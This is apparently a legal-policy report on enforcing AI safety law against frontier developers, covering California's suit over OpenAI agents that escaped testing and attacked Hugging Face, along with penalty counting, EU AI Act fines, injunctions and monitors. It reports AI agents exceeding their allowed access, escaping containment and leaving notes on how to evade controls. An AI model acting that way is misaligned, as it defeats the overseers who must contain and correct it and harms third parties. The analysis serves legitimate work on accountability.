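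On the public evidence, the nuisance claim looks weaker than the deception claim. If the state lost on nuisance, it could still seek an injunction, its main remedy, under the UCL. But after a finding of deception, a judge would probably only order OpenAI to stop making false claims, and OpenAI could comply by promising less. A nuisance finding would concern the testing itself and would justify an order to make the testing safer.

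### Can OpenAI blame the agents?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and described agents able to take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This may be an accurate account of the technology, but Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), a California law in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

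AB 316 would prevent OpenAI's lawyers from arguing that the company is not responsible because the agents chose to attack Hugging Face. The law leaves defendants free to raise other defences and to offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the blame. OpenAI's lawyers could call an engineer to testify that no earlier model had escaped from a comparable environment and that nobody had reason to expect this one to. They could still present facts about the agents' independence, but they would have to use them to argue about what OpenAI should have anticipated.

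Bonta most needs to defeat the defence that AB 316 leaves open, which helps to explain why he attacks the idea of "rogue" AI so early in the complaint and emphasises foreseeability so heavily.

How far AB 316 applies to this case is also uncertain. The law refers to harm that AI is alleged to have caused "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff here is the People of California. A claim that the attacks injured the public fits that wording reasonably well, but a claim about future attacks fits less well because the harm has not occurred. The question hardly arises for the deception claim, since people at OpenAI wrote the statements about safety, and the agents' autonomy would not make those statements true if they were false.

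AB 316 also does not establish anything that the state has to prove. If Bonta relies on a computer-crime law that requires knowledge, he still has to show that a person or the company had that knowledge. OpenAI's lawyers could point out that this knowledge is missing without blaming the AI.

### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that the state seemed to be singling the company out over a problem that "every major AI lab" had found. He told the Associated Press that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He added that OpenAI would continue to work with the Attorney General's office.

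He has a point about the industry, since Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Both are based in California, so Bonta could have sued them in the same courts. Myrow suggested that an order against OpenAI could send a signal to its rivals, but it would not bind them, and OpenAI alone would bear the cost of the case in the meantime.

The reply is a weak legal defence. An authority does not usually have to sue every offender at once, and it can reasonably start with the most serious case. Other companies' failures do support an argument that containing these models is hard and that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors. But if every major laboratory had identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. Rivals' insecure testing also does not answer the claim that OpenAI deceived the public by saying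 its own testing was secure when it was not.

### The other states

On 14 October, the attorneys general of eight other states each sued OpenAI in their own state courts, alleging that it had advertised ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others, according to Associated Press. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. Florida had filed a similar case on 1 June, which also pleads public nuisance and names chief executive Sam Altman as a defendant (PPC Land, 2026). These suits are closer to ordinary consumer cases than California's because they concern a product on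 sale and the people who used it. California's suit concerns experiments that OpenAI never sold, and the victims it identifies did not need to be customers. A ruling that ChatGPT's design deceived parents would therefore do little to help a court decide whether OpenAI's test environments were adequate.

More states may join California in pursuing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack itself. Fifteen attorneys general have ordered OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, according to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. They specifically want any notes that an agent left "for future versions of itself" on how to escape the company's controls. The preservation demand doesn't commit the states to suing, but destroying the records now would be a serious mistake.

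### The case since November

Little has happened in public since the filing. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported that Bonta defended the suit in his weekly newsletter on 22 November, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". The article mentioned no ruling and no formal answer from OpenAI. The company's first substantial filing could be a demurrer, a motion arguing that the state would have no valid claim even if all its allegations were true. The nuisance claim is the obvious target because a judge could decide before discovery whether the risk of future cyberattacks can count as a nuisance.

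## Setting the fine

If California wins its unfair-competition claim against OpenAI, the judge must impose a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so the total depends mostly on how many violations the judge counts. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also cap penalties per violation, but at much higher amounts. The EU ties its cap to the developer's turnover.

| Law | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
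| SB 53 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for a later one |
| Unfair Competition Law (UCL) | $2,500 per violation for each defendant |
| AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 also requires a penalty to reflect the "severity of the violation", but the penalty clause, as published by Public.Law, does not explain the phrase. New York has a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement.

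The EU's €15 million figure sets the limit only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because above that level three per cent of turnover is more than €15 million. In California and New York, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer is $500 million. If a dollar is worth a euro, the percentage would therefore set the EU limit for every company that either state can penalise under its main clause.

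### Fines under the AI Act

Article 101 lets the European Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model that intentionally or negligently:

- infringes the Act's rules for such models;
- fails to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- refuses the Commission the access it needs to evaluate a model;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as a new safeguard.

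The same maximum applies to all four, so an AI developer that gives a false answer to hide a breach risks as large a fine for the answer as for the breach. EU competition law, by contrast, caps fines at 1 per cent of turnover for misleading answers and 10 per cent for cartels. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises developers to put their replies through legal review and accuracy checks.

A false answer might also be easier to punish than the incidents the Commission has been asking about. The Hugging Face attack took place in July 2026, and Article 101 did not apply until 2 August. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Commission cannot fine it for conduct before that date, even though the underlying duties had applied to new models for a year. It could not make that argument about the replies it sent in November, or about an unsafe practice that continued after 2 August.

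When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the amount must be proportionate and appropriate. The Commission must also consider any commitments the provider made under the Code of Practice or in a formal dialogue. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A provider that followed most of the Code could ask for leniency, but the Commission could treat a broken commitment as evidence that the provider knew what it should have done.

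The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out the procedure. A developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing, up from 14 in the draft rules, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The reply cannot exceed 50 pages, which is short for a dispute over whether a company tested a frontier model properly, but annexes containing only evidence do not count towards the limit.

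Once it has the findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with confidential passages removed. Normally, only named lawyers, economists and technical experts from outside the company can see the other documents and the unredacted versions, and they cannot share them with the developer's staff. This could be awkward in an AI case, because the people best able to answer a technical criticism of a model often work for the developer.

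The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct continues, the five years start when it stops. Each request for information restarts this period, up to ten years in total, not counting time spent in court. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing a case. The Commission can reopen a case that it closed because of misleading information.

### What counts as one violation?

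The UCL does not define what counts as a single violation, so California judges decide case by case. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California Court of Appeal reviewed the methods earlier courts had used.

The leading case, from 1979, concerned an estate agent who had placed a misleading advertisement in newspapers eight times. Prosecutors wanted to count violations by the number of people the advertisement reached. The court calculated that the circulation of the Los Angeles Times alone could then produce a penalty of more than $2.5 billion, which would violate the constitutional right to due process. It instead counted at least one violation for each time the advertisement was published, with more for people who read it or responded to it.

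Later courts allowed larger counts of violations when a company aimed its message at particular people. In 1993, a court counted every misleading letter that a lawyer mailed to homeowners. In 2013, another based its count on a percentage of the estimated audience for a tax company's advertisements.

The Johnson & Johnson case concerned pelvic mesh implants made by the company's subsidiary Ethicon. The trial judge found that Ethicon had hidden serious risks from doctors and patients for nearly 20 years. He counted each misleading instruction leaflet and marketing communication as a violation and set the penalty at $1,250 for each, half the maximum. The total was $343,993,750, which implies about 275,000 violations.

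The appeal court cut the award to $302,037,500. It removed the penalties for thousands of conversations at sales visits, sponsored meals and health fairs, because the state had no evidence of what the sales staff had said. It upheld the rest and rejected Ethicon's argument that the judge should have counted days instead. An authority suing an AI developer could prove the content of a published policy more easily than the content of a sales conversation.

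Some of those violations fell under the UCL and others under California's false advertising law, which has its own $2,500 penalty. Press accounts of California's suit against OpenAI mention no false advertising claim, so the state may not be able to add that law's penalties to the total.

A trial judge found that the online retailer Overstock had misled shoppers by comparing its prices with inflated ones. According to the lawyer Lawson, the judge considered counting the Californians who saw the comparisons, the sales made through those pages or the days on which Overstock broke the law. He chose to count days, the method that Ethicon wanted, and Overstock benefited. Legal Newsline reported that he thought the other methods would produce excessive penalties. Kelley Drye's *California Court Imposes $6.82 Million Civil Penalty in Comparative Pricing Action* also mentioned the difficulty of knowing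 how many people had seen the advertisements.

For the first part of the period, Overstock owed $3,500 a day: $1,000 for each of three kinds of violation and $500 for having no controls to prevent them. The total penalty was $6,828,000, according to the appeal court's opinion in *People v. Overstock.com, Inc* (Rivera, 2017).

Judges can also set a small penalty per violation when there are many violations. *People v. Ashford University, LLC* (Severson & Werson, 2024) describes a case in which a court ordered a private university to pay $22 million, at $9 per misleading sales call. The appeal court found that the count had wrongly included some calls.

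### Counting OpenAI's violations

With two named defendants, each violation could cost up to $5,000 if the court holds both liable. The result varies enormously with the method:

- If the judge counted the 80 incidents in which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents, the maximum would be $400,000.
- If the judge counted days, a misleading statement that stayed online for a year would cost up to $1.8 million.
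- If the judge counted readers, a statement that 100,000 Californians had read would cost up to $500 million.

A public web page is more like the newspaper advertisement in the 1979 case than a letter to a particular homeowner, so a count of every possible reader is unlikely. But OpenAI may have records of how many people opened the page, and it could probably identify corporate customers who received a safety document before signing a contract. Numbers from those records would be easier for the state to defend than a newspaper's circulation.

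The judge would then choose an amount for each violation. Relevant factors under the UCL include the seriousness, persistence and duration of the misconduct, whether it was wilful, and the defendant's assets, liabilities and net worth. In the mesh case, the penalty was less than half of one per cent of Johnson & Johnson's $70.4 billion net worth, so it was difficult for the company to claim that it could not pay.

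A very large total could still breach the constitutional bans on excessive fines. Courts judge this partly by what similar laws allow. In the mesh case, the California Court of Appeal considered a $1 million limit in a federal law on medical devices. It accepted that this limit, if relevant, favoured Ethicon, but upheld the award because of the company's serious misconduct, the harm to patients and its parent's wealth. OpenAI could similarly cite SB 53's $1 million limit. The state would reply that this limit applies to each violation, and that SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

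### Is a framework ignored for 90 days one violation or 90?

Suppose a developer promises in its SB 53 framework to monitor all internal use of a dangerous model, then runs the model for 90 days without monitoring it. The maximum penalty is $1 million if this counts as one violation, or $90 million if each day counts separately. In New York, counting each day separately could bring the penalty to $268 million, with $1 million for the first day and $3 million for each day after it. A New York court would first have to decide whether the higher penalty for "later" violations covers those in the same lawsuit or only those that follow an earlier penalty.

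The developer's argument for counting a single violation is stronger. SB 53 penalises a company that "fails to comply" with its framework, which naturally describes a continuing failure as one breach. California's legislators wrote a daily penalty into the state's water-pollution law but not into SB 53. They also made the SB 53 penalty depend on severity, so a judge can already impose more for a 90-day breach than for a one-day breach.

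The state would answer that this leaves the developer with no financial reason to stop once it reaches the $1 million limit. Courts must interpret SB 53 liberally, and in UCL cases they have tried to relate the number of violations to what the defendant stood to gain. A developer that saves money every day by not monitoring its model gains more the longer it waits. But judges needed to count many violations to make the UCL's $2,500 penalty meaningful. SB 53's limit is 400 times that amount, so courts have less need to do the same.

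A court would be more likely to count separate decisions than days. If the developer failed to monitor three models and released each one without a promised test, it would have broken six commitments and could be fined up to $6 million. The state could strengthen its case by identifying each model, test and approval separately. A company could reduce its possible fine by writing one broad promise instead of several specific ones, which gives it another reason to be vague.

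### A developer with 20 billion in turnover

For a developer with annual turnover of 20 billion, the EU maximum is 600 million, treating dollars and euros as equal. California would need 600 SB 53 violations or 240,000 UCL violations to reach the same amount. The UCL figure is plausible, since the appeal court in the mesh case upheld penalties for about 241,600 violations under the two consumer laws.

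| Penalty | Amount | Time the developer takes to earn it in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| One UCL violation | 2,500 | 4 seconds |
| One SB 53 violation | 1 million | 26 minutes |
| 90 SB 53 violations | 90 million | 39 hours |
| The reduced Johnson & Johnson award | 302 million | 5.5 days |
| EU maximum | 600 million | 11 days |

These are maximums, and an authority's first penalties under a new law may be well below them. By early December 2026, neither California nor the Commission had announced a penalty against a developer under SB 53 or Article 101.

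### Anthropic's published revenue

We can apply these limits to Anthropic using its public share filing of 26 October. Its revenue was $4.585 billion in 2025 (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*) and rose to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). American securities rules require such a filing to include audited annual accounts, but half-year figures can be unaudited. OpenAI filed for its own share sale in June (Outlook India, *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*), but it did so confidentially, and the public cannot see the accounts in a confidential filing.

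At the same one-to-one exchange rate between dollars and euros, the EU maximum would be about $138 million based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Based on 2026 revenue, it would be at least $489 million, even if the company earned nothing after June. If revenue in the second half of the year only matched the first, it would be $977 million.

The date of a decision could therefore matter more than many of the arguments about the gravity of the violation. In competition cases, the EU normally uses turnover from the financial year before the Commission's decision. If the same rule applies under the AI Act, a fine imposed in 2027 for a 2026 violation would be subject to the much higher limit, so a fast-growing developer would have a reason to want a quick decision.

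California's fixed limit on fines matters less as a company grows. The maximum fine for one SB 53 violation would have equaled just under two hours of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but only 16 minutes of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Turnover is also a crude measure of what a company can afford. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge caused mainly by its rising valuation. Its operating loss was $693 million, and it held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. A $489 million fine would equal about 70 per cent of the operating loss but less than half of one per cent of the cash and investments. Anthropic's 2025 results included $1.5 billion for settling a copyright case brought by authors, about three times the hypothetical fine.

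### How large must a fine be to deter?

A fine deters a developer that cares only about money if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule:

p × F ≥ G

Here, *p* is the probability that the developer will have to pay, *F* is the fine and *G* is the gain.

Suppose a developer would gain 50 million by skipping a safety test and has a 20 per cent chance of being fined for it. To offset that gain, the fine must be at least 250 million, because 20 per cent of 250 million is 50 million. For the company with 20 billion in turnover, that is 1.25 per cent of turnover, well within the EU limit. To reach the same sum under SB 53, California would have to prove 250 violations, each at the maximum penalty of 1 million. If a court found only one violation, the penalty would be less than the developer's gain even if the developer were certain to pay it.

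A gain of 50 million would not be unusual for a company of this size. If a new model raised its revenue by 10 per cent, skipping a test to release it nine days earlier would bring in roughly that much before running costs. The chance of a sanction may be lower than 20 per cent, because somebody has to discover the breach, an authority has to bring a case, and the case has to succeed. If the chances of those steps are 50, 60 and 70 per cent, the overall chance is 21 per cent.

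Delay weakens the deterrent further. If a company discounts future costs by 10 per cent a year, expecting a fine of about 403 million in five years deters it only as much as a fine of 250 million today.

Taking away a company's profits from a breach, as California hopes to do with OpenAI, reduces the fine required. In the example, a developer that had to surrender its 50 million gain would have to be fined only another 200 million to bring the total to 250 million. An authority can also reduce the fine required by making a sanction more likely. If better records and outside audits doubled the chance of a sanction to 40 per cent, a fine of 125 million would be enough without any surrender of profits.

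### Do developers need fines this large?

The formula leaves out punishment by customers, investors and the public. If the developer would be exposed only when an authority penalised it, and exposure would cost it 100 million in lost business, the necessary fine falls from 250 million to 150 million. For a company about to sell shares, the loss could be much larger. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported on 26 October that some investors had cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week. That drop is more than 800 times the maximum EU fine in the worked example.

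But those investors were reacting to details about Anthropic's finances, so the fall is not evidence that markets punish unsafe testing. Customers may also overlook a skipped test that caused no visible harm, especially if every leading developer has had similar problems. The threat of reputational damage is likely to add most to the deterrent after a public disaster, whereas SB 53 allows a penalty for a broken commitment before anyone is hurt.

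A stronger objection is that high maximum fines could make developers less candid. In the mesh case, Ethicon asked for a lower penalty because it had reviewed its warnings internally, but the court thought the review made it more likely that the deception was deliberate. An AI developer's lawyers might conclude that staff should write down fewer doubts about a model. Counting every misleading document as a separate violation could also discourage companies from publishing more than the law requires.

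A discount for developers that report their own breaches could reduce this problem without making breaches profitable. In the example, a developer that conceals its breach faces a 20 per cent chance of a 250 million fine, an expected cost of 50 million. If the authority charged slightly less than 50 million for a promptly reported breach, reporting would be cheaper than hiding it. A much larger discount would encourage reporting but let the developer keep most of its gain. None of the three laws sets such a discount, though California can treat a reported breach as less severe and the Commission can consider the report when deciding what fine is proportionate.

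## Ordering a developer to change its conduct

A developer that gains $50 million by skipping a safety test can easily pay SB 53's maximum of $1 million for one violation. A court order forbidding it to release the model until it runs the test would remove the gain. An order is therefore most useful when the danger continues and the available fine is small. It can also turn a developer's vague promise into a precise requirement. A fine is simpler when the misconduct is over, because the authority does not have to decide what the developer should do instead or spend years checking that it complies.

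### Article 93 of the AI Act

According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request a provider of a general-purpose model to:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright, training summaries and, for foreign providers, a representative in the EU;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an official evaluation of the model has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about one at EU level;
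- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

"Request" is a mild word for this power, since the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties on security and systemic risk. The Commission would probably have to use the second item to make OpenAI improve its test environments, which means it would have to evaluate a model first. In November 2026 it was still asking questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

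The third item has no such condition. The article's opening words limit all three items to what is "necessary and appropriate", according to the text reproduced by the legal publisher Better Regulation. Read literally, the article sets fewer conditions for having a model withdrawn than for having its risks reduced. An EU court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because the Commission's measures must be proportionate and the Commission would have to explain why a milder measure would not work.

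Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A company that runs a model on its own servers can obey such an order by cutting off European users. But if it has published the weights, copies people have already downloaded will keep working.

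Withdrawal is also a poor remedy for dangerous testing. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Even if the Commission persuaded a court that the Act covers the summer's incidents, it could not withdraw a model that was never on the market.

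### Making a voluntary promise binding

During a structured dialogue, a provider may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can offer changes to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law.

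After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments. If the AI Office raised concerns about another escape, OpenAI could offer that promise as a formal commitment, with technical details and a deadline. Once the Commission adopted a decision making the commitment binding, OpenAI could no longer drop it on its own. A clause of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy could become binding in the same way, even though the company calls that policy voluntary.

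The Commission cannot make a voluntary policy binding unless the developer offers it. But a company facing an evaluation, a fine or the loss of the European market has good reasons to offer something.

Commitments may also cover conduct that the Commission could not otherwise control. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments under competition law may agree to more than the Commission could have imposed on them. If the same reasoning applies to Article 93, a developer could make binding commitments about internal testing even if it was still unsettled whether the Act covers unreleased models.

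The penalty for breaking such a commitment is not entirely clear. Article 101 allows fines for ignoring a measure "requested" under Article 93 but does not separately mention commitments. The Commission could argue that breaking a binding decision infringes the Act. More cautiously, it could request the same step as a measure and fine the developer if it refused again.

EU competition law expressly allows the Commission to fine companies for breaking commitments. In 2009 Microsoft committed to offering European users of Windows a choice of web browsers, and the Commission relied on the company to report on its own compliance. For 14 months, from May 2011 to July 2012, about 15 million users did not see the choice screen, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. The Commission fined it €561 million in 2013.

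### What American courts can order

SB 53 authorizes the Attorney General to seek a civil penalty but not an injunction. Its only provision for injunctions lets employees ask a court to stop retaliation against them.

New York's original RAISE Act let the Attorney General seek injunctions, but the amended Act's enforcement clause mainly provides for penalties. To get an order, the Attorney General would probably use section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, a general power to seek injunctions and repayment from businesses that engage in repeated or persistent fraud or illegality. Skipping several tests would probably meet that standard, though skipping one might not.

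In California, a judge can order a developer to change its conduct under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). The law lets the judge prohibit an unfair practice, appoint a receiver and make a company return money it obtained through the practice. The state could prove a breach of SB 53 under the UCL's "unlawful" branch and ask for an injunction. SB 53 preserves other remedies, so an objection that legislators deliberately provided only for penalties looks weak. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), the California Supreme Court even let a private company use the UCL to enforce a criminal ban on selling tobacco to minors.

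Anyone who intentionally violates a UCL injunction faces a further penalty of up to $6,000, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The penalties for a 90-day violation would therefore total at most $540,000, which is less than one maximum penalty under SB 53. The threat of contempt is probably more persuasive, because a judge can jail a person who refuses to do what an order requires until they do it.

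For a long time, judges could only order companies to return what they had taken from others, such as subscription fees paid because of a false claim. A 2023 law lets the Attorney General ask for other profits too. This matters in a case about testing because the developer did not sell the experiments.

Under nuisance law, a judge can order a company to remove the hazard or pay for its removal. In the lead paint case, the trial court ordered the manufacturers to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting and repairing homes, though the appeal court later narrowed the order. A court might similarly order an AI developer to fund secure test facilities.

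An injunction must state clearly what the company may not do, so an order to "test your models safely" would be too vague. In California, an appeal normally suspends an order to take positive action but not an order to stop doing something. A judge worried about an imminent escape would therefore do better to ban certain tests until the developer has a sealed environment than to order it to build one.

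### Florida's request to stop OpenAI developing models

Florida wants a much broader order. On 28 September 2026, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI and Sam Altman, as part of the lawsuit he had filed in June. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), he wants to bar the company from:

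- developing any AI model without independent third-party safeguards and approval;
- offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida;
- collecting data from Florida children under 13 without written notice of its practices;
- misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, reliability and accuracy;
- misrepresenting that ChatGPT has human attributes, or letting it prolong conversations to keep users engaged.

The motion relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. Uthmeier argues that he needs to show only a "clear legal right" to an injunction, which he can do by showing that he is likely to win, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*. In a 2019 decision that supports his argument, a Florida District Court of Appeal accepted that the state does not have to plead actual damages and described the clear legal right as the state's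 "sole burden". A private plaintiff would normally also have to show that it would suffer irreparable harm without the injunction.

Much of Uthmeier's evidence comes from OpenAI. Altman had told the UN Security Council that the company "should not train models" unless it could make an extremely strong case that people could keep them under control. In the motion, which Stan (2026) quotes in *Stop calling it safe*, Florida claims that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". This works better as a rhetorical point than as a legal argument, because OpenAI's support for industry-wide rules is not consent to an order that would bind OpenAI alone.

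Most of the terms concern how OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people in Florida, which consumer law ordinarily covers. The first term, however, restricts development, and a model may be trained in another state without involving any consumer. Tom's Hardware noted that the provision Florida cites makes an injunction "effective throughout the state" and doubted that it would have force elsewhere. The reported terms also don't identify the third party or specify what a model must do to be approved. A judge could grant the restrictions on children and advertising but refuse the one on development.

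OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida filed the motion, and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. An injunction would take the decision about when to resume away from the company while the case lasted.

OpenAI had earlier moved Florida's suit to federal court, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September for lack of jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The injunction request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* listed no ruling as of 18 November.

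The eight states that sued OpenAI in October also want a court order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, the Hindustan Times reported. There is no accepted test for such alignment, so the order could operate as an indefinite ban.

On 12 November, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to freeze the most advanced AI development at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business. They are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), and no court had ruled on their claims by the following day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As private plaintiffs, they must first show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct.

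### The Facebook orders

Most cases end in a settlement, so companies often help write the orders that bind them. The FTC's first order against Facebook became final in August 2012. It settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly shared it or made it public. The order banned further misrepresentations about privacy and required a privacy programme and outside assessments every two years for 20 years.

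Four months later, the FTC would allege, Facebook removed from its main privacy page a warning that apps used by a person's friends could obtain that person's data. Facebook continued to share the data. One app collected information on up to 87 million people, and its developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015. Its assessor, the accounting firm PwC, reviewed the two years to February 2017 and concluded that the company's privacy controls were working effectively. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after newspapers published a whistleblower's account.

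In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle with the FTC. That was about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue, three times the share the EU can take under the AI Act. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it could demand this much because Facebook had allegedly violated an earlier order. The settlement also imposed a stricter order, which a federal judge approved in April 2020.

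| Subject | 2012 order | 2019 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| New products | Cover their privacy risks in the general programme | Review and document the risks of each new or changed product before launch |
| Outside assessor | Reports every two years | Reports every two years, must gather its own evidence, and the FTC can remove it |
| Senior managers | No personal certificate | The chief executive and compliance officers certify compliance |
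| Board | No special committee | An independent privacy committee |
| Incidents | No general reporting duty | Report within 30 days if an incident affects 500 or more users' data |

Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement. One of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left in place the business model and financial incentives behind the violations. The stricter assessments found more problems. In May 2023 the FTC proposed tighter restrictions, saying that the new assessor had identified several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. Facebook's parent company, Meta, disputed the allegations.

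An assessor can truthfully report that a company follows its procedures without noticing that they do not work. An AI developer could pass such a review by producing a signed checklist for every test, even if agents could escape from the test environment. The monitor needs the right to attack that environment or to hire someone who can do so.

### Supervising an AI developer

Few people could do this job. Christoph describes the AI Office's unit for models with systemic risk as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". He cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Many of the best-qualified people work for developers or, like METR's researchers, depend on them for access.

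The authority should choose the monitor and decide what it can access, even if the developer pays. A court could also divide the work between technical evaluators, who would attack the test environment, and forensic accountants, who would check dates, approvals and computing records. That would be easier than finding one organisation able to do both.

An order that names a model could be out of date within months. If it covers every model that the developer rates as "High" for cybersecurity, the developer has a reason not to give its models that rating. A safer clause would also cover models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, or that score above a set level on a test run by the monitor. The tests themselves will need replacing as models improve, so the order should let the monitor propose changes every six months, with a judge deciding only if the developer objects. The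 Facebook order partly avoided going out of date by requiring a review of each new product instead of listing existing ones.

Verifying that a developer has stopped doing something is harder still. OpenAI's September pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", meaning any work in which a model operates other software. A monitor would first need a list of the affected models. Without one, OpenAI could decide which models counted as its "most capable".

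Training a large model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so the monitor could look for training during the halt by comparing the developer's job logs with cloud suppliers' bills and records from the chips. It could also take a digital fingerprint of each model's weights when the halt began and check later whether the weights had changed. But the developer could train a copy under another name, and it could easily hide a short evaluation on a few chips among ordinary customer requests.

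A developer might honestly certify that it had halted an activity when its agents were still carrying it out. According to ECO, Virkkunen said that AI companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. An order to halt an activity should therefore require the developer to revoke the agents' passwords, computing accounts and network access. The monitor can then test whether any of them still work.

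## What other fields show about fines and voluntary codes

As of early December 2026, there had been no penalties under SB 53 or the AI Act, so nobody has measured how they affect developers' conduct. The closest evidence comes from studies of polluters, parents and chemical companies, and from Europe's attempts to fine large technology firms.

### Fines on paper mills

A company rarely knows its real chance of being fined, so it guesses from how the authorities treat others. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) tested whether a fine on one American paper mill changed how other mills in the same state behaved. It used records from 1988 to 1996 on 217 large mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions. Each mill had to report its discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the records included violations that no inspector had noticed.

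The mills had 423 recorded violations, and regulators imposed 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. The average fine was $48,000.

In the year after a mill was fined, the probability of a violation fell by about two-thirds across the state. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, because nearly all of the drop came from an effect common to every mill. That common effect shrank to about 27 per cent in the second year. Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect.

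A fine 10 per cent larger reduced violations by only about another 1 per cent. If the same were true of AI, California would gain more by bringing a modest case soon than by waiting years to bring a very large one.

The result depends on only 24 fines, which regulators did not hand out at random. Compliance was also already high. Just over 2 per cent of mills were in violation in an average month, so a two-thirds reduction would take the number from about 20 mills per thousand to about seven. The mills also reported their own pollution, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign that they reported differently when an inspector was present.

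Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed mostly US evidence in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*. They also concluded that enforcement reduces later violations, both at the targeted firm and elsewhere, and that it lowers total emissions. Some companies that already complied cut their pollution further below the legal limit after a fine nearby, according to *Environmental Enforcement* (2012), The Regulatory Review's summary of Gray and Shimshack's paper.

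It is hard to say how far this applies to AI developers. There are so few of them that every safety lawyer in the industry would read the first penalty decision closely, which could strengthen the effect on other companies. But the mills all discharged the same two pollutants under numerical limits, so a manager could easily see that his own mill might have committed the same offence as a neighbour's. AI developers write their own frameworks. If California fined OpenAI for skipping a test that only OpenAI had promised, Google would learn that the state was willing to sue, but very little about whether Google's differently worded promises were enforceable.

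Developers are also much richer than the typical mill. *When and Why Do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) found that in the 1980s, paper mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. This is a reason to doubt that audits without penalties would much influence the biggest developers.

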